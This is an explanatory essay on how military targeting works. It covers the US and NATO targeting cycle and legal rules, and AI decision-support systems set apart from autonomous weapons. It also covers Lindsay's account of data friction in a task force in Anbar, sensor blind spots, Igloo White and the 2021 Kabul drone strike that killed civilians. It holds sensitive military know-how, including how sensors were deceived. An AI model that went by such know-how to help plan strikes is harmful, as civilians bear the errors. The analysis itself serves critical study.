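# How data systems in military targeting produce knowledge and shape choices

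## How armed forces choose what to strike

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force selects the places, objects and people it will act against, ranks them, and matches a weapon or other means to each. Most of the work happens at desks, often long before anyone fires. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and estimated that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work.

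To choose targets, armed forces use data such as satellite images, intercepted calls, old reports and database entries. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, defines a target as a facility, person, organisation, piece of equipment or virtual entity that performs a function for the adversary. A camera can show a roof and the trucks parked beside it, but somebody has to infer what function they perform.

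### The six phases

The United States and NATO both use a targeting cycle, in which a force repeatedly sets aims, develops and approves targets, strikes them and assesses the result. The cycle's six phases have only slightly different names in the US manual and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

1. Objectives and guidance. The commander states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target matter most and what limits apply. In NATO the member governments first approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies.
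2. Target development. Intelligence staff study the adversary as a group of connected systems, pick out the parts that matter, build a file on each and propose targets for a list.
3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists match weapons or non-lethal means to each target, a task known as weaponeering. They also carry out collateral damage estimation, the procedure that predicts civilian harm from a planned strike.
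4. Commander's decision. The commander approves, rejects or changes the ranked list, and assigns forces to the targets on it.
5. Planning and execution. Units plan their missions in detail, check that the target still makes sense, and strike.
6. Assessment. Analysts estimate what the strike did and whether to repeat it, and their findings feed into the next round of guidance.

In practice the phases overlap. The second is among the longest because it can require specialist knowledge. In Ekelhof's example, hitting the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and ruin a plant that the attacker may later have to pay for, so the planners need someone who understands refineries. Analysing a whole target system in this way can take many months and ought to begin in peacetime. But preparing targets in a country one is not fighting is politically sensitive, and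 Ekelhof warned that an alliance that held off preparing them might run out within days or weeks of a war's start. US regional commands keep target databases for their parts of the world in peacetime, so the first targets of a war are likely to come from records written before it began.

The 2018 manual is the newest public US edition. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and April 2026, but neither version is public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions fifty revised definitions, so the 2018 wording is probably out of date in places.

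### Planned targets and targets that appear

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about in advance. Some have a fixed strike time, while others are on call, meaning the strike is planned but its time is not set. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be listed targets that were not in the day's plan or targets that nobody expected to find.

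For these targets, the force runs a shorter sequence inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor picks up something that may matter (find). Operators turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is (fix), then keep it in view (track). In the "target" step, staff check the law, the commander's guidance and the no-strike list of places protected from attack, such as schools and hospitals. They also estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and decide whether to strike. "Engage" is the strike, and "assess" is a first look at the result. NATO adds an "exploit" step before the assessment.

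The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour at both speeds but accept less detail at the faster one. They count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, but they don't set a fixed amount. The crew of an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to run the whole sequence from that aircraft, after a much shorter approval. Planned targets also go through the short sequence, but the steps mostly confirm decisions that staff made earlier.

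### Vetting and validation

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, such as whether a building is really used as the analyst reported. Target validation checks whether the target serves the commander's aims and is lawful to strike. According to Ekelhof, officers at validation ask whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fight), whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, what collateral damage is likely, and what would happen if it were left alone.

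Validation mostly tests the description of a target against aims and rules. If an analyst has described a clinic as a barracks, the lawyer and the operations officer can each do their jobs properly and still approve the target, unless one of them checks whether the description is true. They may do so, and Ekelhof says validation should also cover the credibility of the underlying analysis, so checking the facts and checking against aims and rules overlap somewhat.

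Vetting is optional in the 2018 US manual. The commander requests it from the intelligence agencies for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs' reason is that agencies that vetted everything would have too little time for the risky cases. Ekelhof argued that all targets need vetting before nomination, because skipping it could lead to mistaken strikes and violations of the law. NATO removed vetting from its 2021 doctrine, leaving the matter to each nation. The Joint Chiefs' argument is fair, but optional vetting means the commander has to know which target descriptions are doubtful before anyone has checked them.

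### Three legal rules

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces choose what to strike. The best-known written rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though many of its rules also bind states as customary international law.

Distinction means that a force may aim its attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a school, which becomes a military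 objective if enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one if they leave. A description that was correct when it was written can therefore become wrong as circumstances change.

States disagree about what to do when it is unclear whether an object is contributing to military action. NATO's text contains a presumption that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not. The United States entered a reservation to that sentence in 2021, arguing that this presumption could demand more certainty than combat allows.

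The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. The duty to verify is harder to apply to the upkeep of a database than to a pilot looking at a building.

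Proportionality applies when a lawful target remains and some civilian harm still looks unavoidable. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula settles what is excessive, and the Joint Chiefs write that casualty estimates alone will not determine whether a strike goes ahead. The "reasonable commander" standard asks what a competent commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Because the law judges the decision on that information and not in hindsight, the source of the information is important.

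The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, holds that people must make the legal judgements about targets and weigh information from all available sources. It adds in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that the output of a single computer system is unlikely to be enough to decide whether an object is a lawful target.

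### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather or analyse data and offer recommendations to people, but does not itself apply force. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) adopts a definition of autonomous weapons as systems that, once a person activates them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system produces only an output, such as a label, a ranking or a suggested course of action, and a person must act on it before anything happens to the target.

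Computerised decision support is decades older than current AI systems. A traditional program follows rules that people wrote and gives the same answer to the same input. For example, it can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system, such as those in the US military's Maven programme, derives its own rules from examples. It might label an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. This helps when nobody can write the rule down but, as the ICRC points out, it also makes it harder for a user to see the basis for the system's answer.

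Both terms are open to dispute. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning at a time when the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons systems. Practice may also change. According to NDTV, the April 2026 doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

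### A warehouse, from first image to approval

In a hypothetical case, a commander has made the enemy's rocket supply a priority, and a satellite passes over a large warehouse on the edge of a port town. The satellite's sensor records a roof, a loading yard, six trucks, a time and a position, but not what is in the trucks.

The image goes into an archive. A week later an analyst looking for rocket depots finds it, along with two older pictures of similar trucks. She also searches a bulk archive, a large store of intercepted or recorded data that the force keeps for later search without curating it target by target. It contains a phone call in which someone near the port mentions a delivery.

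On that evidence she opens a target record, the database entry that describes a place, object or person as a possible target. In the US system of 2018, the entry is stored in the Modernized Integrated Database, the Defense Department's central store of general military and target intelligence. The warehouse gets an identifying number and a function, which reduces three pictures of trucks and an ambiguous phone call to the label "munitions storage". The database continuously copies its contents among hundreds of sites, so the label soon appears on other people's screens. It also appears in the warehouse's electronic target folder, a set of web pages that software assembles from databases and image stores when a user requests it.

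Analysts next use software to model how much losing the warehouse would disrupt the rocket supply. They develop and nominate the target using a suite of programs called the Joint Targeting Toolbox. The commander sees no special risk of error and does not ask for vetting. A validation board compares the record with the commander's guidance, the law and the no-strike list, finds no conflict, and adds the warehouse to the joint target list. If an aid agency rented half the building but nobody had entered that in the record, the board would see no reason to object.

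Weaponeering software then uses the building's size, shape and hardness to calculate which bombs would destroy it and how many it would take. Another program estimates collateral damage; Ekelhof mentions one called DCiDE. Neither calculation tests whether there are rockets in the building.

By phase 4, staff condense the long folder into a short brief. On the planning screen, the warehouse takes up one line of a ranked list, with its function, the exact point to hit, a proposed weapon and the expected civilian harm. Legal and intelligence advisers are present, and the commander can approve the target, refuse it, or suspend it for lack of intelligence. The commander is deciding whether to strike a munitions store, but a single analyst gave the warehouse that label several systems earlier, based on an interpretation of some trucks.

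An AI decision-support system could do much of this work, from spotting the trucks to suggesting the weapon. The ICRC warns that merging many steps into a single output may leave a person able only to accept or refuse it. But the invented warehouse reached the commander's screen without any AI. How much of a decision is already settled in the data systems before a commander sees it?

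## How an organisation's data systems shape what it knows

In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes the six months he spent in 2007 and 2008 at the headquarters of a US special operations task force in western Iraq, as both a naval reservist and an academic researcher. He argues that the unit's computers, files and routines did little to show its members what was going on around them, and mostly reinforced the preference for raids that they had arrived with.

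### Epistemic infrastructure and data friction

Lindsay uses the term "epistemic infrastructure" for the equipment and working practices that enable and limit what an organisation can know about its surroundings. It includes databases, networks, report formats, security clearances, weekly meetings and habits such as saving files in a particular folder. In the warehouse example, the optional vetting rule is as much a part of it as the database.

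The term "data friction" comes from Paul Edwards, a historian of computing who studied climate science. In *Friction*, Edwards (2010) defines it as the time, energy and attention needed to collect, check, store, move, receive and access data. He distinguishes it from computational friction, the struggle to turn data into information and knowledge. He also describes metadata friction, the effort of creating and maintaining descriptions of data, including provenance, which is the record of where and when a piece of data originated and what people have done to it since.

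Friction arises wherever data pass between people, machines, organisations or formats, and each time some of the data may get garbled, misread or lost. *Science friction* (Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of weather records. Forecasters predict the weather for the near future, so until recent decades they put little effort into storing and cataloguing old readings. Their records were good enough for forecasting, but climatologists need those old readings over many decades. Because weather stations move, change instruments and sometimes change country, climatologists have to reconstruct each station's history and correct the readings for it, often one at a time.

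Some data friction is deliberate, such as the friction caused by military secrecy rules. *The politics of data friction* (2017) includes regulation and culture, as well as equipment, among the causes of data friction.

Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, used the terms fog and friction more broadly. Fog was the uncertainty around most of the facts a commander acts on. He used friction for the small mishaps that accumulate and make even simple things difficult in war, and he traced it to danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance. Data friction is only the part that comes from handling records, and it also occurs in offices that face no enemy. Clausewitz did not want to count administration as part of the actual conduct of war. Lindsay thinks this separation no longer works, because so much of modern war is office work, and the systems a force buys to reduce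 uncertainty also create new uncertainty.

Data friction also differs from individual bias. An analyst who dislikes a tribe may misread a report about it, and a fairer colleague could correct the mistake. But if the report form has no space for tribal ties, both will probably leave those ties out. Data friction is different from a lack of data, too. The task force had far more files than its staff could search, and collecting more would have made the friction worse unless somebody sorted the new files.

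### Data are made

Lindsay quotes Edwards's argument that "we literally make data", although people speak of it as something to be picked up, like fruit. Someone decides which events to record, who or what will record them, and which words or categories to use. But the data aren't invented. A temperature reading depends on the weather as well as on where somebody put the thermometer.

In the task force, for example, the SEALs (US Navy commandos) who ran informants asked them mainly about suspected insurgents. While getting to know an informant, they often discussed local politics and why people fought or changed sides, but they recorded those conversations in a separate computer system for managing sources, or not at all. An analyst who later searched the finished informant reports would find many suspects but very little about politics, and could easily take that for a description of the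 province.

*Roundtable XII-9* (2021), by Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, reviews a later book by Lindsay. In her review, the security scholar Myriam Dunn Cavelty argues that an organisation's picture of the world can also change the world. Lindsay's article contains a possible example. A raid on the wrong household might push an angry relative into the insurgency, and the next report linking that family to insurgents would then be correct.

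### The task force in Anbar

By the end of 2007, violence in Anbar province had fallen to its lowest level since the war began. Tribes that had once fought the Americans had asked them for help driving out al-Qaeda in Iraq. The roughly 30,000 US marines responsible for the province were concentrating on security and reconstruction. The task force had about 400 people and belonged to Naval Special Warfare, the SEALs' branch of the Navy. It reported through a separate chain of command and could choose its own missions.

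The SEALs strongly preferred "direct action", meaning raids to capture or kill. "Indirect action" meant working through the local population, such as by talking to tribal leaders, training Iraqi forces or supporting aid projects. Lindsay worked on the indirect side as "nonlethal effects officer", coordinating relations with the tribes, civil affairs projects and some intelligence work. He was also a "tech", the unit's word for its lower-status support and intelligence staff. There were twice as many techs as "operators", the SEALs who carried out raids. The operators had trained together for eighteen months, while most techs joined shortly before departure and their skills varied.

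From headquarters, he observed more than 200 raids, in which the unit captured more than 300 people. His colleagues knew he was a researcher, but he could not record them and had to leave out classified details of operations and intelligence methods.

The unit modelled itself on Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which ran the most secretive American raiding units. Under General Stanley McChrystal, JSOC had developed a method called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse", or F3EA. Intelligence staff identify a suspected insurgent (find) and establish where he will be and when (fix). A team captures or kills him (finish). Specialists then question prisoners and go through any phones and papers (exploit), and analysts use the results to work out who else belongs to the network and find the next target (analyse). In theory, the last two steps let each raid reveal a little more of a hidden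 organisation, and the raids come faster than it can replace its losses.

### From a report to a raid

The task force got its intelligence from intercepted communications, drone video and informants. Technicians in a secure room received the intercepts and "sanitised" them to protect the source before passing them on. They might, for example, disguise a telephone intercept as a report from an agent. An analyst outside the room could then no longer judge the report by its real origin.

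Junior staff watched the drone video and saved whatever clips they found interesting, in folders named after the target they were watching. The clips couldn't be searched by location, so they were almost impossible to find for anyone with a different question. Informant reports could be so vague that they fit almost any Iraqi man, such as a description of someone with a moustache and a traditional robe. Some collectors emailed their reports as Word documents to avoid the official filing system, and others told an operator what they had heard, which left little to check later. Staff also spelled Arabic names in several ways, so a search for "Muhammad" could miss "Mohamed".

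Analysts combined this material into diagrams of people and the links between them. One analyst entered sheep in the "person" category to track the particular animals a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons, an entry that would baffle anyone who didn't know the reason for it. Many links were labelled only "associated", and a link based only on phone calls could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator. The diagrams also helped persuade headquarters to approve a raid, because they made the targeted man look more important to the insurgency.

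The task force mostly chose its targets before writing the commander's guidance that was supposed to determine them. Its three sub-units picked up names from earlier SEAL teams, marines, Iraqi forces, militias and informants, and headquarters then wrote guidance that justified the names they had chosen. Headquarters also kept a "top ten" list, which it divided evenly between the sub-units to avoid seeming to favour any of them, even though the insurgency was not equally strong in all three areas. Anyone who saw only the list might have taken it for the ten most important insurgents in the province.

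Each suspect then had a target intelligence package, a set of PowerPoint slides that introduced him and summarised the evidence. The slides left out the doubts and guesses behind them. Techs could have raised those doubts but usually kept quiet. Lindsay found little outright coercion, but operators wanted targets, and supplying them let the techs feel part of the hunt. The more work people had put into a target, the more valuable he seemed.

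After that the work became much more orderly. Analysts studied the man's pattern of life, a description of his routine inferred from surveillance over time, and waited for a "trigger", such as phone activity that placed him at a known address. The SEALs planned the raid in a standard document that covered movement, communications and emergencies. They also had to state how the raid would affect local people, and nearly always wrote that it would "disrupt the insurgency" and "send a message", without saying what the message was.

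Sub-units tended to submit their plans at the last minute because this made approval more likely. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, the sub-unit could answer that the raid would at least give its Iraqi partners some practice. Headquarters did worry about "dry holes", raids that failed to find their target, because they used up scarce aircraft and looked bad in the statistics. But the commander was most likely to refuse a raid because it was too dangerous for the Americans, and less likely to refuse one because the intelligence was weak. The legal officer also influenced approvals. The one who served with Lindsay used the rules of engagement to find ways to approve raids, whereas the previous one had used them to hold operations back.

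### Weak feedback

During a raid, headquarters staff filled in a spreadsheet called the mission tracker as the team reached each milestone. The tracker had no field, such as the target's name, that tied the mission directly to a target, and it held little about the outcome. Afterwards the sub-unit made a "storyboard" slide with photographs of captured people and weapons. The slide said "Jackpot" in large coloured letters if the team had caught its target.

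The "exploit" and "analyse" steps got much less attention. Operators treated the search for phones and papers as tidying up, or as a way to gather evidence for Iraqi courts. When analysis took a long time, the results rarely reached the SEAL team that had found the material. The unit judged interrogators by conviction rates rather than by whether they produced new leads. SEALs also disliked the suggestion that a prisoner might be innocent or know nothing, since they had risked their lives to catch him. So the unit usually moved on to the next name on its list, and the raids never became the search that F3EA was meant to be.

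This left basic questions unanswered, such as how often raids caught the intended person, how often they caught someone else, and whether they weakened the insurgency at all. To find out, someone would have had to get files from several offices, learn how each office labelled its records, reformat everything by hand, and repeat the job as new raids took place.

The unit's file server held over a million files. It gained 526 more on an average day, half of them duplicates of existing files, and staff had copied dozens of files thousands of times. Folders were nested ten deep on average. A new SEAL team arrived every six months and tended to move the previous team's work into folders with names like "old shit" or "Rob's stuff", then recreate nearly the same work. When a higher headquarters asked for figures, officers often told the sub-units to send another report, although the sub-units already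 had twenty kinds of regular report to write.

In Lindsay's account, people wanted to do well and were always trying to improve their files, but their changes often left others with incompatible formats. Lindsay doesn't accuse anyone of hiding bad results.

### How friction could favour raids

Friction normally slows an organisation down, so it seems odd that it could push one in a particular direction. Lindsay's reasoning goes roughly like this:

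1. The records did not fit together, so they were useful only if people kept copying, reformatting and explaining them.
2. Staff had limited time and skill, so they repaired some paths through the data and left others broken.
3. They repaired the paths that led to what the unit already valued, which was raids.
4. Information for raids therefore became easier to use, while information about tribes, the economy and local opinion stayed scattered or unwritten.
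5. Commanders saw a steady supply of people to capture and few worked-out alternatives, and they had no good record of results that might have changed their minds.

He concludes that the data system amplified the unit's existing preference.

The state of the server and the spreadsheets solidly supports the first two steps. The third rests mainly on the fact that the same people, using much the same software, were orderly in planning raids but disorderly in choosing targets. Preference may not be the whole reason, because people also tend to fix the mistakes they can see. As Lindsay also points out, a badly planned raid could get a SEAL wounded that night, while the unit might never hear about an Iraqi family hurt by a badly chosen target.

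The last step is the hardest to establish because SEALs who could choose their own missions would probably have carried out many raids even with perfect files. Lindsay calls that freedom a core problem and says technology did not create it. It is still plausible that poor records made the unit raid more, or with more confidence, than it otherwise would have, but he has no measure of how much more.

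### One unit and one observer

Lindsay could not measure how the raids affected politics in Anbar. He suspects they had little effect on al-Qaeda in Iraq, and notes that the top names on the target list when he arrived were still there when the deployment ended. He also reports no obvious incident of civilian deaths in those six months, which he thinks may have owed as much to luck as to care. His study does show that the task force had no reliable way to find out whether the raids did more harm than good.

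He is open about having been in charge of the work that the operators neglected. One of them might have described the same months quite differently.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who has spent time in headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote in the roundtable that everything in the Anbar account rang true. Biddle was less sure whether the cases test Lindsay's theory or only illustrate it, and asked how much good information handling matters in war compared with numbers, firepower or morale. Lindsay replied that ethnography, studying people by living and working among them, is excellent for building theories but may be less suited to testing them. Another officer, Dubaz (2016), similarly complained that in Afghanistan, processes meant to clarify the situation for special operations units only added to the confusion. This suggests the trouble was not confined to one headquarters,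 though two officers' impressions can't show how common it was.

Lindsay's doctoral thesis, *Information friction* (2011), compared the Iraqi case with the Battle of Britain in 1940, when the Royal Air Force used radar to direct its fighters. The British had far simpler equipment and much less friction, which is good evidence that better technology isn't enough by itself. But the two cases differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

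### Would integrated software cure it?

Much of what went wrong in Anbar looks fixable. A shared database could require a target's name before a mission was opened, record each report's source, remove duplicates and attach a location to every video clip. Anyone could then count how many raids had caught the right person. Lindsay agreed that the video problem was solvable in principle, but the unit lacked both the expertise and a common cataloguing system. He also thought that drone strikes might allow better oversight than raids, because many people in government could review their digital records.

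The problem with a shared database is that somebody has to decide what it contains. If the SEALs had designed it, it might have recorded a suspect's phone and house in detail but left out the tribal leader whose nephew lived there. Scattered files at least allowed the SEALs, the marines and the civil affairs staff to keep different pictures of Anbar. A single compulsory system could have made the SEALs' picture look official and given it to all three groups.

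*Information Technology and Military Power* (Lindsay 2020) argues that standard systems work well when the problem is also stable. British air defence in 1940 had such a problem, and Lindsay calls the result "managed practice". In Anbar it was unclear who the enemy was, and the answer kept changing, but the SEALs applied the same routine anyway, which he calls "insulated practice". On this view the messy files were only part of the problem, because the routine they served was too rigid. With integrated software, the task force would probably have learned how often it caught the right man, but tidier files would not have led it to ask whether it should have been hunting that man at all.

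Standard descriptions of data also take work to write. Edwards and colleagues found that scientists on one large climate project expected to spend up to two days filling in the questionnaire for a single computer simulation. They argue that people who use data usually need to talk to the people who made them, even when such records exist. A busy targeting staff would have good reason to skip both the records and the conversations.

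### Lindsay on AI

Lindsay has since applied similar reasoning to AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, though both may be scarce in war. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, frequent practice and stable rules. Armed forces that adopt AI will probably introduce more standard procedures to make up for lacking these conditions, and may end up with more administrative complexity than they can manage. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, expects AI to worsen coordination problems more than it reduces them.

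In March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, he wrote in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that AI can make organisations more efficient but can also amplify their biases. He says decision-support software became invaluable for finding suspects and planning raids in the special operations of the 2000s, and that systems like Maven later became essential to that way of fighting. He also thinks a good organisation can make up for weak technology. But the Anbar fieldwork came long before systems like Maven, so applying its conclusions to them is an inference.

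Current AI could remove some of the friction that Lindsay saw. It could match different spellings of a name, find duplicate slides and extract targets' names from a million badly filed documents. It could not reliably recover the true source of an intercept from a report that disguised it, or supply a conversation about tribal politics that nobody wrote down. If the task force had asked such a system whom to raid next, the answer would have come from files that its staff had filled mostly with information about suspects.

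## What sensors record and what they miss

The choices behind files like those in Anbar begin with collection, when a force decides which places to watch, with what kind of sensor, how often and for what sign. A drone crew ordered to look for armed men near a bridge will return with footage of the bridge and probably a count of armed men. The crew may also have filmed a market on the way without anyone noting it.

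In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue that targeting keeps what sensors can measure and drops the rest, including the reasons an enemy fights. Their example is the Human Terrain Teams, which US forces sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge. In their view, the military largely set the teams' work aside once remote surveillance came to lead the campaigns.

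### Four kinds of sensor

An optical satellite measures sunlight reflected from the ground. In good commercial images, each pixel covers a square of ground about 30 centimetres wide, so a truck is easy to recognise, but a person seen from above covers only a pixel or two. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and measure the echoes, which works at night and through cloud, though the pictures are harder to read. Neither kind of satellite shows people indoors. Most imaging satellites pass over a place only at intervals, so an analyst has to infer what happened between passes. The analyst also has to infer what a building is for. A barracks that has become a clinic may keep the same roof and outer wall, and any visible signs of the change appear only in images taken since, so the age of the imagery matters in the case of the Minab school.

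Drone video records light or heat, sometimes for many hours. Roofs, trees and vehicles hide people from the camera, and a close view shows more detail but less of the surrounding street. Analysts infer a person's age, sex and intentions from a small moving shape, and software that detects people works from the same pixels. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State fighting position, and then struck the building. A military review found that the object was a child, according to The New York Times, which obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Lindsay found that even good footage may be of little use later if nobody can search it by place.

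Interception equipment sometimes captures the words of a call and sometimes only the metadata, such as who called whom, when and for how long. Someone then has to work out, often from a translation, who was speaking and whether a remark was an order, a boast or a joke. The equipment misses face-to-face conversations, messages sent by courier, and communications whose network or encryption the force can't break into. An intercept can also reveal a real threat but not which house or car it concerns.

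Phone location data shows where a handset is, and an analyst has to infer who is carrying it, because people lend, share and sell phones. An estimate from phone masts can be wrong by hundreds of metres in a city and by kilometres in the countryside, while satellite positioning is usually accurate to a few metres outdoors. UMBAU's *Targeting as a Closed Circuit Operation* describes how armed forces now combine drone images with phone-network metadata and population data. But people without phones, including most small children, are missing from the phone data. If planners estimated the number of people in a house by counting handsets, they would count a family of eight with two phones as two people.

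Using several sensors helps most when their blind spots differ. A grandmother who stays at home and has no phone could be missing from all four kinds of data.

### Why "no civilians observed" is not "no civilians present"

A person can be missing from a surveillance report because nobody pointed a sensor at the place, because the sensor could not detect the person (through a roof, for example), or because the sensor detected the person but nobody noticed or wrote it down. The first omission calls for watching another place, the second for using another sensor or waiting, and the third for reviewing the footage. But the report reads the same in all three cases, with no mention of civilians.

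An empty screen is weaker evidence that nobody is there when the sensor is less likely to show people who are present. Suppose staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that a family is in a walled compound, and that an hour of video would show the family nine times out of ten. If nobody appears, the chance that the family is there falls to about 9 per cent. If the family mostly stays indoors and the video would show them only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent. If the family would be asleep inside for the whole hour, the video could not show them, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

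If p is the probability that civilians are present before the sensor looks, and d is the probability that it would reveal them if they were, then the probability that they are present after nobody has been seen is p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). A real strike team would struggle to estimate d, but a commander who hears "no civilians observed" can at least ask whether the camera would have shown them.

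### Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south through Laos on a network of jungle routes known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In 1966 a group of university scientists, the Jasons, proposed to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the United States watch the roads with electronic sensors and bomb what they detected. The Air Force ran the resulting system, Igloo White, from late 1967 until the end of 1972.

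Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the sensor system of that name. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 battery-powered sensors in strings of five or six. Some were microphones that hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes, while others stuck in the ground and measured vibration. When a truck set one off, an aircraft circling overhead relayed the signal to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched it to the sensor's position. Analysts used the order and timing of the signals to work out a convoy's direction and speed and predict where it would be next. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. Since the sensors gave only a rough position, the aircraft used weapons that covered an area.

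The sensors registered sound and vibration, from which analysts had to infer the presence of trucks. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool sensors that detected human scent. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, adds that the North Vietnamese could deceive a sensor by playing a recording of truck noise.

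A larger problem was coverage, because the Air Force could place sensors only along routes it already knew about, in a network that may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails. The North Vietnamese also floated fuel drums and watertight bags down rivers, which made no sound or vibration for the sensors to detect. Colonel Charles Morrison, a staff officer, found it hard to explain this to colleagues who were "so truck oriented". The standard vibration sensors could detect a person walking within 165 feet at most, and less in rain forest, so planners put off the campaign against soldiers on foot. One defector said his group of about 300 men had travelled deep into Cambodia without seeing even a tyre track.

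In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic beforehand but had not revealed the switch to a full-scale invasion. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the estimates were wrong because staff assumed the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Air Force knew about.

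### Counting the trucks

The Air Force judged the campaign largely by how many trucks it destroyed or damaged, and it first claimed 20,926 for the 1970–71 dry season. Yet Nalty reports that analysts at the surveillance centre, using sensor data and other information, estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. New trucks arrived during the season, and aircraft could hit a repaired truck again, but these events would have had to be very common to explain a sixfold difference. General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the air force responsible, later said that claims had at times been double the enemy's total number of trucks.

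Gunship crews tried to document their claims on videotape. Photo interpreters could confirm no more than half the reported hits, partly because fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so some of the unconfirmed hits may have been real.

Over four dry seasons the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, while North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 per cent, and many other officials discounted them by about 30 per cent. But the Air Force historian Eduard Mark found a rough match between the trucks North Vietnam imported and those the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, though he said this did not prove the claims. Part of the disagreement is probably over what to count, since the 46,000 includes damaged trucks.

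Estimates of how much cargo got through varied just as widely. The Air Force initially reported that 11.7 per cent of the supplies entering Laos in the 1970–71 season had done so. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had run an office analysing the war for the Pentagon, thought more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield.

Only some of this is evidence about the sensors, because gunships mostly found their own trucks and the published figures don't separate out the strikes that sensors prompted. Major General Alton Slay, who oversaw the air operations, doubted that anyone could prove the night attacks aimed from sensor data had killed "a single truck". But the sensors worked well at Khe Sanh in 1968, where they tracked North Vietnamese troops around a besieged Marine base. The defenders had a small area to cover and knew the enemy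 was coming to them. In Laos, the Air Force had reasonable information about trucks on known roads but too readily treated it as information about the whole supply system.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, ISIS-K, attacked a gate at the airport and killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, up to seven of them children. U.S. Central Command (2021), which was responsible for the operation, described these events in a press briefing by its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie.

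In the 36 hours before the strike, American commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The strike cell, the team that watched the video and directed the strike, had up to six Reaper drones over a compound that intelligence linked to the group.

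At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at a compound. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him, and drones followed the car for the rest of the day. It picked up another man with a bag and went to a second compound. At 11:19 three men unloaded bags and jugs there, and at about the same time the Americans learned of intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men at the second compound loaded the car with items that the strike cell took to be explosives. The driver then dropped off his passengers one by one and, at 4:51 p.m., backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, and the strike cell took him for an accomplice. A single missile hit the car two minutes later. The fireball was larger than the strike cell expected, which seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives.

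The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International, which had its office in the second compound. The analysts had been wrong about the explosives, and Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

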